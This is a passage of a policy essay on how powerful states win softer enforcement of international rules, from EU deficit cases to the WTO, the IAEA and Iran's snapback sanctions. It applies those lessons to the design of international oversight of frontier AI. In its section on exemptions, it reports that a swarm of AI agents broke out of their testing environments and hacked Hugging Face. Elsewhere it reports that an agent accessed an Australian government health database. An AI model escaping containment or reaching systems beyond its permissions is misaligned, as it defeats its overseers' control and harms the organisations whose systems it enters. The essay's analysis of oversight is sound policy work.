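Voting power and the quality of the national administration were each measured on a separate rescaled index. One more point of voting power was associated with about 7% more reasoned opinions, and one more point of administrative quality with about 4% fewer. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. A country's income per head had no clear effect.

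Powerful states receive more reasoned opinions than weaker ones, which suggests that they cannot frighten the Commission into dropping cases. Börzel therefore concludes that power helps governments resist enforcement rather than prevent it. Italy, France and Germany often drag their cases out until they reach the court, whereas Portugal and Denmark tend to give in early.

Power does not explain every country's behaviour. The United Kingdom had as many votes as France and Italy but a much better compliance record, while Greece, Portugal and Belgium had few votes and poor records. *Caving in or Sitting it Out?* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke, 2012) found that Belgium, like Italy, sometimes failed to comply even after a second conviction.

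The statistics have two further weaknesses. The equation compares different countries, and only a few of the 15 had many votes, so lasting features of France and Italy could produce much of the result. Voting power also depends heavily on population, and a large country has more companies and citizens who might report a breach, so part of the difference could arise because more of its breaches are detected.

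Börzel also finds that members comply with almost all EU law almost all the time. In *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of Börzel's book, Finke contrasts this limited noncompliance in the single market with more serious breaches in sensitive areas, including the rules on budget deficits.

### Suspending the deficit rules for France and Germany

EU members must keep their annual budget deficits at or below 3% of national output and aim to keep public debt at or below 60%. The Stability and Growth Pact, agreed in the 1990s, set up an enforcement procedure that could end in fines for countries that use the euro. The Commission assesses each budget, but the Council of finance ministers decides. Ministers from countries with excessive deficits could therefore vote on each other's cases.

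In 2002 the Commission recommended an early warning to Germany, whose chancellor was facing re-election. The Council did not issue the warning, but it also dropped a similar one to Portugal on the same day, so the German decision alone does not show that a large state got special treatment.

The Council's decision of November 2003 is stronger evidence. The Commission wanted to move France and Germany closer to sanctions because their deficits were still excessive. Too few ministers supported this, and the Council suspended the procedures instead. The Commission challenged the suspension at the ECJ, which ruled in July 2004 that the Council could not suspend a procedure in this way without a recommendation from the Commission. But the court could not force ministers to vote for sanctions, and the Council took no further action against either country.

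In March 2005 EU members made the deficit rules more flexible for everyone. France and Germany, which had already been given an exception, helped bring about the change. Governments could get longer deadlines, and the Council had to consider more reasons that could excuse a deficit. One was the cost of European unification, and Germany wanted this to include the cost of its own reunification.

Baerg and Hallerberg, in *Explaining Instability in the Stability and Growth Pact*, tested whether large states regularly got such help. Each year the Commission drafted an opinion on every member's budget plans, and the Council could change the text before adopting it. They compared 224 draft opinions on 15 states, from 1998/99 to 2012/13, with the final versions and judged that the Council had made 67 of them, about 30%, less critical.

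France and Germany accounted for about 14% of the opinions but nearly 26% of those the Council softened. These figures imply that it softened more than half of their opinions and about a quarter of everyone else's. The Council softened France's opinion 11 times, but those of Spain, Ireland, Denmark and Luxembourg only once each.

After allowing for economic conditions, elections and public opinion, the estimated chance of a softer opinion was 41% for the four states with the most votes (Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom) and 27% for the others. The estimated chance was also 48 percentage points higher for the population most hostile to the EU than for the least hostile, so small states with sceptical voters could win concessions too.

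This method measures changes made by governments but not any leniency already in the Commission's first draft. The Commission may also have written harsher drafts for large states because it expected ministers to soften them, in which case the final opinions would be less unequal than the edits suggest. The link between a state's size and softening weakened when Baerg and Hallerberg left out France and Germany, so much of the evidence comes from those two countries.

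Some governments seem to have foreseen the advantage of leaving decisions to ministers. *Noncompliance risk, asymmetric power and enforcement design* examines governments' positions in negotiations over the fiscal rules from 1997 to 2012. Governments at greater risk of breaking the rules wanted more discretion in enforcement. Those that also had many votes wanted a larger role for the Council.

### From France's exemption to the cancelled fines of 2016

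After the euro crisis, the EU borrowed the WTO's idea of making decisions hard to block. Under rules dating from 2011, many proposed sanctions against euro members take effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects them, so ministers can no longer stop these sanctions by failing to agree.

The reform did not end the influence of large states. Baerg and Hallerberg (2022), in *Council Checks of the Commission under the European Semester*, found that edits from 2011 to 2018 were still linked to voting power, though no longer to public hostility to the EU. The reform also gave governments more reason to press the Commission before it makes a proposal. In May 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, its president, said the Commission had given France leeway on its deficit "because it is France".

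Spain and Portugal also escaped fines in 2016. Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1% of output and Portugal's was 4.4%. On 12 July 2016 the Council agreed that neither country had done enough to reduce its deficit, which allowed fines of up to 0.2% of output, or about €2 billion for Spain. The Commission recommended setting the fines at zero, citing the difficult economic situation and the countries' past reforms, and the Council accepted this in August.

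Portugal had few votes, so voting power cannot fully explain the decision not to fine Spain and Portugal. Both countries had been through severe recessions, and a fine would have made their deficits worse. Germany's finance minister, usually an advocate of strict rules, reportedly lobbied against fining Spain, whose conservative government was trying to stay in office. If he did, Germany partly protected Spain, and Portugal may have benefited because the Commission could hardly fine it alone for the same breach.

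According to Pohle (2019), another reason the Commission is reluctant to open deficit procedures against elected governments is that it has no direct mandate from voters. This reluctance would protect members of any size, although a confrontation with a large country would attract more attention.

Large states do not always get their way. In November 2018 the Commission moved towards a deficit procedure against Italy, whose weight in Council votes was close to France's. Italy's borrowing costs were rising, and after weeks of argument it cut its planned deficit for 2019 from 2.4% to 2.04% of output. France ran a deficit of just over 3% that year without facing a procedure, but the two cases differed. Italy's public debt was much higher, at 131% of output by Börzel's figure, and a one-off tax change inflated the French deficit.

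The Council has since opened deficit procedures against both large and small states. It opened them against France, Italy, Belgium, Hungary, Malta, Poland and Slovakia in July 2024, and against Austria in July 2025. Romania had been in a procedure since 2020. The Council gave France until 2029 to correct its deficit, Malta until 2027 and Italy until 2026. Belgium, a small state, later received the same deadline as France, and Italy expected its deficit to fall much faster, so France's longer deadline does not necessarily show favouritism.

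Under rules that took effect in 2024, a euro member that fails to act can be fined up to 0.05% of output every six months. These fines are smaller than the old ones and may be easier to impose. The clearest test of equal treatment would be whether France and Malta faced the same fine, relative to their economies, for missing their targets by the same amount.

### Losing a case and paying for it

WTO panels and the ECJ often rule against powerful states, and those states often comply, as the United States did over steel in 2003. But states don't all face the same consequences for refusing. The United States could ignore a ruling for Antigua with almost no consequences, pay Brazil to put off retaliation, and later leave rulings in China's favor unresolved. France and Germany lost part of their case in court in 2004 but kept their deficits and faced no sanctions.

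This fits Stone's prediction that court-like procedures limit favouritism, but only up to the ruling. Power has more influence on what happens afterwards, when the winner must retaliate or governments must vote for sanctions. It can also affect who sits on the court.

Unlike most IMF borrowers, the United States, France and Germany were mainly protecting themselves. Their records are therefore better evidence of whether a powerful state can escape the rules than of whether it can get leniency for an ally.

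## Where unequal terms could enter oversight of frontier AI

International oversight of frontier AI would mainly have to constrain powerful states, because most companies building the leading models are American or Chinese. As of late November 2026, no global body had the power to inspect these companies, and governments disagreed about whether to create one.

### Government positions in late 2026

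On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on the Finnish president's website. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability levels. Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

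Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the appeal at its launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reported that Japan and India were also missing. The appeal is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

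The United States opposes global governance of AI. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejected it, according to Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control", The Irish Times reported. A few days later, after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, he explained why he did not want closer cooperation with China either: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." The administration would rather set standards by exporting American technology, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

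China did not sign the Norwegian-Finnish appeal, but it supports a role for the UN. On 23 September its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" in the Security Council. He spoke of aligning strategies and technical standards, which is much less than agreeing to let inspectors into Chinese companies.

The United States and China have also begun to deal with each other directly. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both statements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it is unclear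 which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

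Ten days earlier, a meeting hosted by France had produced a broader declaration. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments, including France and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

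The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results, and share information about serious incidents. However, they left oversight to "competent national authorities" and set no penalties. Libnanews (2026) noted that the French government's announcement also gave no timetable. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

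### Proposals from researchers

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the race towards superhuman AI, proposed a much stricter arrangement. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and track the advanced chips that such runs need. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twenty times that many calculations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

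The limit would be the same for everyone but would restrict the United States and China most, because few other countries have companies that train models on this scale. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. The draft does, however, give the United States and China different roles in verification from those of other members.

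Separate roles for the United States and China could make checks stricter or softer. If their inspectors examined each other's data centres, both countries would have a strong motive to find a breach. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar inspections in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and each side stationed inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. But rivals can also agree to overlook activities that both want to continue, and the other members would know only what the two chose to share.

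Another proposal from 2025 combines an "IAEA for AI" with an "NPT for AI". Governments could give an inspectorate like the IAEA the same access in every country, but a treaty that copied the central bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have to divide states into two classes. States that had reached a certain capability by a certain date could keep their most advanced models. Others would promise not to build such models and accept full inspection, in return for access to the benefits.

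This line would be much harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons. A nuclear explosion is easy to identify, and few states had set one off by 1967. AI capabilities improve within months, and some companies publish their models for anyone to download. The threshold would also determine whether China belonged to the privileged class. If Trump is right that the United States leads "by a lot", a high threshold could leave China out, and China would be very unlikely to sign such a treaty.

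Other researchers want to build verification into the chips themselves. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare these records with the developer's account of its training runs.

Suppose a fraction *f* of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* chips at random. If the records are reliable, the chance *P* that the sample includes at least one of those chips is approximately:

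*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a forbidden training run used 1% of the chips, inspectors who checked a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding it. They would not need to visit every data centre, so the method could be cheap and work equally well in strong and weak states. But if a government could keep some chips out of the sample and use only those for the run, inspectors would have no chance of finding it, however many other chips they examined.

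Checks built into chips could also apply to only one side. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, so it would monitor foreign buyers but not data centres in the United States. China already distrusts such features. In July 2025 its regulators summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip sold to China. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

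### Five points at which terms could soften

Unequal terms could enter oversight of AI through its membership, exemptions, inspections, findings or penalties. The two diplomatic texts leave much of this undecided.

| | Norwegian-Finnish appeal | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | Any UN member could | Governments and companies that volunteer |
| What is exempt | No mention of military systems; mandatory testing applies before release | No mention of military systems; the duty to have a shutdown mechanism covers training and internal use |
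| Who inspects | Independent evaluators, perhaps with an international institution | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Who declares a breach | Undecided | National authorities, by implication |
| Who penalises | Undecided | Nobody named |

### Who joins

States can avoid all the duties of an agreement by not joining it. So far the governments with the most to lose from strict oversight have stayed out, while most of those that signed the September appeal have no leading developer of their own. Because of this selection effect, good compliance by the signatories would be weak evidence of how the United States or China would behave under the same rules.

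The Paris declaration partly gets around a government's refusal to make commitments by including companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted commitments that their government did not. But Google and Meta stayed out, and a company can't admit foreign inspectors if its government forbids it.

The UN already has two AI bodies that cover all its members, a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a forum for discussion, but neither has the power to inspect. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, said in an interview for *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that governments cannot review these arrangements until 2027 or 2028. He called persuading the United States to value the UN "extremely uphill".

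Even an institution that included every UN member would not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. To count chips as they left the factory, the institution would need a special arrangement with Taiwan, to which China might object.

Staying out of an agreement can also improve a state's terms. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after its members had agreed to pay for the transition to other chemicals. The United States or China could wait for concessions on AI, and both have more leverage over AI than they had over refrigerants.

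### What is exempt

Developers use their models internally before they release them, so a duty to test before release can come too late. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments before any release and hacked the software platform Hugging Face, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts.

The Paris declaration covers this stage better, because in it developers promised to have ways of shutting down a model "including during training and internal use". However, the promise applies only to operations within their control, which may not include an agent that has escaped onto another organisation's computers.

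Military projects are the most likely to be exempted, and there are precedents. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, excludes national defence. Any government can use such an exemption, but states with large military AI programmes benefit most because more of their work falls outside the rules.

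Under the voluntary offer agreements, the United States itself decides which nuclear sites to withhold from the IAEA. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement could let a government exempt a data centre by giving its owner a military contract. Inspectors could not easily dispute the exemption, because the same model can write software for a bank or an air force.

The understanding that Bessent described in November would not close this gap. It concerns how armed forces use AI in their decisions but does not limit what they may build. Neither government has announced any way to check compliance.

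### Who inspects

Under the Paris declaration, each government would oversee the developers in its own territory. If the United States joined on these terms, American officials would judge American companies, and other countries would have to trust their judgment. Governments might also apply different standards. Libnanews reported that after the meeting Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

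Independent evaluators could make national oversight more credible, but developers promised to support their work only "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements. A company could therefore dispute when outsiders may enter and what they may see. The United States used similar discretion to avoid a full IMF assessment of its financial sector before the 2008 crisis.

Inspectors would also need expertise, most of which is in the AI companies. The IMF faced a similar imbalance before 2008, when its staff deferred to the countries with the most sophisticated financial markets. AI inspectors who came from the leading companies, or hoped to work there, might accept those companies' views of what is safe, even without pressure from a government.

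Frontier AI would be easier to inspect than nuclear facilities in one respect, because only a few companies train frontier models and they need very large data centres. The IAEA has good reason to spend little of its budget on the nuclear-weapon states, since it has hundreds of facilities to check elsewhere. An AI inspectorate would not have the same reason to skip the United States and China, because most of what it would need to inspect is there.

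### Who declares a breach

The September appeal describes an institution that would convene states when a model crosses a threshold, but someone first has to decide whether the model has crossed it. The result of a capability test depends on which tools the testers give the model, how many attempts they allow, and how hard they try to bring out its abilities. If the threshold were a score of 50%, a small change of method could lower a model's score from 52% to 48% and so avoid triggering a meeting.

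Governments may care a lot about such margins, as China did about its place in the World Bank's business rankings before the bank's staff altered the data. The problem could be worse with AI, because companies would want to keep test materials secret and outsiders would struggle to repeat the assessment.

Fu Cong's call for consensus could mean only that all states must agree on the framework, which would let each influence the rules before they take effect. If they must also agree on every finding, the United States or China could block a finding against itself, as the losing side in a trade dispute could before the WTO was created.

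The US-China channel gives other countries no right to a warning. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia is not a party to the channel, so in a case like this it would depend on a company, the American government or its own security staff to find out what had happened.

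### Who penalises

An institution modelled on the IAEA would probably have to refer serious breaches to the Security Council. The IAEA's board referred Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. At the September meeting, France argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain. But the United States and China could each veto sanctions against itself or a state it wanted to protect, so referral could lead to sanctions only against other states.

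Each government could instead punish breaches on its own, as winners of trade disputes do. The most powerful penalty would be cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips. The United States already restricts China's access to them, while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. No other state could cut off the United States as easily. In a dispute with the United States over AI, most countries would have as little leverage as Antigua had in its dispute with the United States over gambling.

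Some smaller states have leverage, however. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. The Dutch and Japanese governments both signed the Paris declaration. Threatening to withhold these supplies could give them influence, much as blocking positions gave some states influence over the law of the sea. But the Netherlands and Japan rely on American military protection, so they seem unlikely to carry out such a threat against the United States.

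The draft by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, since it would let members take protective action against a dangerous AI project, including by force in severe cases. A threat to destroy a data centre might deter a small country, but it would be much less credible against a state with nuclear weapons. In practice, this penalty would also fall mainly on weaker states.

### Limits of the lending and nuclear analogies

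A government that applies to the IMF usually needs money urgently, and the IMF can refuse to lend it. An AI institution would have no comparable leverage over the leading states, which would themselves control the chips, the models and much of the expertise. The lighter IMF loan conditions given to elected Security Council members, which were at most protected by a powerful state, are therefore weak evidence of how inspectors would treat the United States. The United States' own record in trade disputes, IMF surveillance and nuclear safeguards is more relevant, because in those cases it was the state being judged.

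The lending studies would become more relevant if access to chips depended on safety conditions. Many countries want American chips, and Washington could require buyers to secure the chips and report how they use them. It might then ask less of governments whose support it valued. A Gulf state that hosts data centres for American companies could become a protected state. Researchers could test for this as they did with loans, by comparing the conditions in export licences for buyers with similar security but different political importance. But the United States would set these conditions itself rather than through an international organisation, so the studies of IMF and World Bank staff would not apply.

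The nuclear analogy has a different weakness, which is that oversight of frontier AI has a broader purpose than nuclear safeguards. Safeguards exist mainly to stop more states from getting the bomb. The IAEA can do that in Japan or Brazil even if it hardly inspects the United States, because a new American warhead does not add to the number of nuclear-armed states. Oversight of frontier AI is also meant to prevent accidents, loss of control and misuse, which can begin at the leading companies.

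Inspectors would also be looking for something less tangible than enriched uranium, which has to be produced in a plant and which they can weigh and seal in a container. Anyone who steals or downloads an AI model can copy it, and the original stays where it was. Many proposals focus on chips because they are easier to count, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number. A limit on computing power would therefore permit more capable models over time unless governments kept lowering it.

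### The price of participation

Supporters of unequal terms can argue that the leading states would not join an agreement otherwise. In Stone's theory, other members tolerate exceptions for a state that would otherwise leave and whose absence would harm them. The United States fits this description because it can develop AI without anyone's permission, and rules that excluded its companies would miss much of the risk. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them".

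Light inspection may also be worthwhile if inspectors choose their targets well. The few facilities the IAEA inspects in the nuclear-weapon states hold most of the separated plutonium under safeguards. A few visits to the largest AI data centres might similarly reveal more than hundreds of visits elsewhere.

The opposing argument is that exceptions for the leading developers would remove oversight where it matters most. The table uses invented numbers to compare a technology whose risk comes mostly from the leading states with one whose risk comes mostly from other countries. It assumes that the total risk is 100, that full inspection halves the risk wherever it applies, and that light inspection cuts it by a tenth.

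| Arrangement | Risk removed if leading states account for 90 | Risk removed if leading states account for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspection everywhere | 50 | 50 |
| Light inspection of leading states, full elsewhere | 14 | 46 |
| Leading states stay out, full inspection elsewhere | 5 | 45 |

If the risk comes mostly from countries other than the leading states, as in the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, softer terms for the leading states give up only 4 of the possible 50. For frontier AI they would give up 36, leaving 14, which is still better than the 5 from an agreement without the leading states. Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, since softer terms may be much worse than equal terms and still better than leaving those states out.

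The choice then depends on the probability, *p*, that the leading states would accept full inspection if the others insisted. If *s* is the effect of light inspection and *e* the effect of full inspection, insisting on equal terms removes more risk on average when:

*p* > *s* / *e*

Here *s* is 10% and *e* is 50%, so other states should insist if they think the chance of success is above one in five. If light inspection were almost as effective as full inspection, they should insist only if they were nearly certain to succeed. If light inspection achieved almost nothing, they would lose little by insisting.

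This calculation leaves out several effects. If a weak agreement gave governments false confidence and they neglected their own precautions, it would be worth less than 14. It could also anger states that accept full inspection, as the lighter duties of the nuclear-weapon states still do. And if negotiations failed, states could try again. On the other hand, light inspection could build enough trust for stricter terms later.

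The most uncertain number is *p*. Trump and Kratsios have repeatedly rejected global governance, but they have never had to respond to a specific treaty that would bind China equally. Their government has agreed to an incident channel and expects to exchange testing methods with China. After a serious accident, or if the American lead shrank, Washington could come to value outside inspection of China more than its own freedom from inspection. A government that hopes for softer terms also has good reason to sound as if it would never accept equal ones, as the American delegation did over the veto in 1945.

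## Rules that could limit unequal treatment in AI oversight

A powerful state that joined an AI agreement could try to vote down its own punishment, keep inspectors out or suppress their findings. Other agreements have rules against each of these, but the strongest states might refuse to join an AI agreement with such rules.

### Barring the accused from voting

The simplest rule bars a state from voting on its own case, as the UN Charter does for some decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Suppose a body with weighted votes needs 70% to impose a penalty. State A holds 50 votes, B holds 20, C holds 15 and several small states hold 15 between them. If A can vote on its own case, it can block the penalty, because the other states hold only 50 of the 100 votes. If A can't vote and the threshold is 70% of the remaining votes, B and C can impose the penalty with their combined 35.

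| Case | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A is accused and may vote | 70 of 100 | A blocks the penalty alone, since the others have only 50 |
| A is accused and may not vote | 35 of 50 | B and C can impose the penalty with exactly 35 |
| A is accused and may not vote, but B is its ally | 35 of 50 | The penalty fails, since C and the small states have only 30 |
| B is accused and may not vote, but A protects it | 56 of 80 | The penalty fails for the same reason |

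Excluding A also lets B block a penalty alone, because B holds 40% of the remaining votes. When everyone votes, the other members have 80 votes and can impose the penalty without B.

Lowering the threshold to 60% would let C and the small states use their 30 votes to punish A. But if B were accused, punishing it would take only 48 of the remaining 80 votes, and A could do so without any other state's support. A threshold low enough to allow punishment of the strongest state can therefore give that state the power to punish any other by itself.

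A state with a reliable ally might well agree to this rule, because the rule would do little to constrain it.

### Penalties that apply unless members cancel them

Another approach is to make the penalty automatic and require a vote to stop it. In the same example, suppose a penalty takes effect unless 70% of the votes are cast to cancel it. If A can vote, A and B can cancel it with exactly 70 votes. If A cannot vote, B has only 20 of the 35 votes needed, so the two rules together prevent a single ally from cancelling the penalty.

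The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used an automatic penalty of this kind, known as "snapback". Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN lifted its sanctions. The other participants were the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Resolution 2231, whose text the UN (2015) published with its account of the vote, set out these steps:

1. Any state in the deal can notify the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
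2. The Council must vote within 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the state that complained reports within the 30 days that the problem has been resolved, the sanctions stay lifted.
4. Otherwise, unless the Council adopts the resolution, the old sanctions return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

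Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto, because the sanctions could return without a resolution. The United States, Britain and France could each bring the sanctions back by vetoing the resolution that would keep them lifted.

However, the deal set a penalty only for Iran. When the United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran could respond only by abandoning its commitments. Russia and China had given up their power to shield Iran, but they could still shield themselves. The arrangement also lasted only ten years, and the resolution ruled out treating the deal as a precedent for other states.

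### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. France told the Council that Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019, had exceeded every limit in the deal and restricted inspections. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got 4 votes in favour and 9 against, according to the UN meeting summary. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay by the same margin (UN (2025)). Both texts fell short of the nine votes that any resolution needs, so the Western powers did not need their vetoes.

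The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to a UN briefing to the Council. Russia, China and Iran reject this. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the Council's work, Russia and China argued that the three European states had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments under the deal. Iran's Foreign Ministry also cites the United States' attempt to trigger the snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, which most Council members rejected. Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the sanctions ended with it.

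The wording favours the European states. The resolution lists them as participants and requires only that a participant believe there has been a serious breach. They had also never left the deal, unlike the United States, which had left by 2020. But the resolution does not settle whether a state that has broken the deal can complain about another, and it gives no court the power to decide.

Russia and China then prevented much of the monitoring. A Council committee and a panel of experts were supposed to oversee the sanctions. The committee works by consensus, and by June 2026 it had no chair and no experts, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast*. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its other committees. On 17 September 2026, 11 members supported an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed it. In the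 Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, British officials maintain that the sanctions still bind every state but accept that the panel will no longer operate.

Russia and China therefore could not block the penalty under the snapback, but they could still block the people who were to monitor it. Similarly, the United States could not stop the WTO from adopting a ruling but could stop it from appointing judges. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would also need automatic staffing rules. For example, inspectors could stay in their posts until members agreed on successors.

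The sanctions have not restored inspections in Iran either. It is hard to say whether they made matters worse, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, before the snapback, and attacked Iran again in February 2026.

The United States and China would have a strong reason to refuse automatic penalties, since each would fear that the other might trigger them on a pretext. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring a technical finding before any state could trigger them. Each country would also have the same power to trigger penalties against the other, and a fixed term would let both reconsider when it ended. But the Iran deal is weak evidence that they would accept, because the permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed only to automatic penalties on Iran, not on themselves.

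### Inspections between rivals

Great powers have accepted intrusive inspections when their main rival accepted the same ones. The United States can withdraw any civil nuclear site from the list it offers the IAEA for inspection, yet for years it let Soviet and then Russian inspectors into its missile bases.

| Treaty | In force | Main inspection quotas for each side | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
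| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | 20 short-notice visits a year, later 15 and then 10 | Inspections ended on schedule in 2001; the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of a breach |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 15 visits a year to check declared data and 10 to count warheads | Expired |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 18 visits a year | Inspections stopped in 2020; the treaty expired in 2026 |

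New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, and inspectors visited bases to check the data. The rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote means of monitoring.

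The United States and Russia agreed to stop New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges. It demanded that the United States end its support for Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Neither demand concerned American compliance with the treaty.

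Russia said it would still respect the limits, but the United States could no longer properly check whether it did. In January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly. That September Russia offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

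These treaties show that powerful states can accept inspection on equal terms, but that such terms depend on relations between the two sides. No third party could order inspections to resume, and if one side refused them, the other side's main sanction was to refuse as well.

Equal terms can also make a powerful state prefer lighter inspections for everyone. During the INF negotiations, the United States proposed inspections at almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union showed it might agree, American officials backed away from the proposal, partly because Soviet inspectors could have visited sensitive American defence and intelligence sites.

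The draft AI treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would similarly support separate checks by the United States and China. But the two nuclear powers had arsenals of similar size, whereas the US government believes it is ahead in AI and so would reveal more than it learned. Inspectors could also count warheads without learning how to build them, while access to a company's training code might reveal its most valuable methods.

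A treaty could limit this loss by having inspectors count chips and check declared uses without reading the code. The United States might then accept inspections because it would otherwise have to rely on intelligence to find out what China was building. The treaty should also give other members the inspectors' main findings, to guard against collusion between the United States and China.

### Findings that no member can veto

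A veto does less damage if it can block a penalty but not the report the penalty would be based on. In Resolution 2231, the Security Council asked the head of the IAEA to report any serious concern about Iran's compliance to the Council and the agency's board at the same time. The IAEA did not need the Council's permission to write a report, though the Council could decide what to do about it.

This separation worked well in 2026. While the sanctions committee was unable to act, the IAEA reported in June that Iran was the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty producing uranium enriched to 60%, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). In September the agency's board, where no state has a veto, voted to refer Iran to the Council. The panel of experts was easier to stop because it depended on the Council for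 its mandate, while the IAEA has its own founding treaty, budget and staff.

A state can still refuse access to independent inspectors. According to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026), Britain's ambassador told the Council in September that Iran had given inspectors no access to its nuclear sites since June 2025. The IAEA can no longer verify what has happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. An AI agreement could treat refusing access as a breach in itself, so that a state could not avoid a bad finding by keeping inspectors out.

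States may fight a report even when it carries no penalty. Russia and China vetoed a US proposal for a panel of UN experts to continue its monitoring. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, claimed that the two countries wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran, while Russia argued that the panel had no legal basis (AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). The United States was not neutral, since it was at war with Iran, but permanent members evidently thought the reports mattered enough to use a veto.

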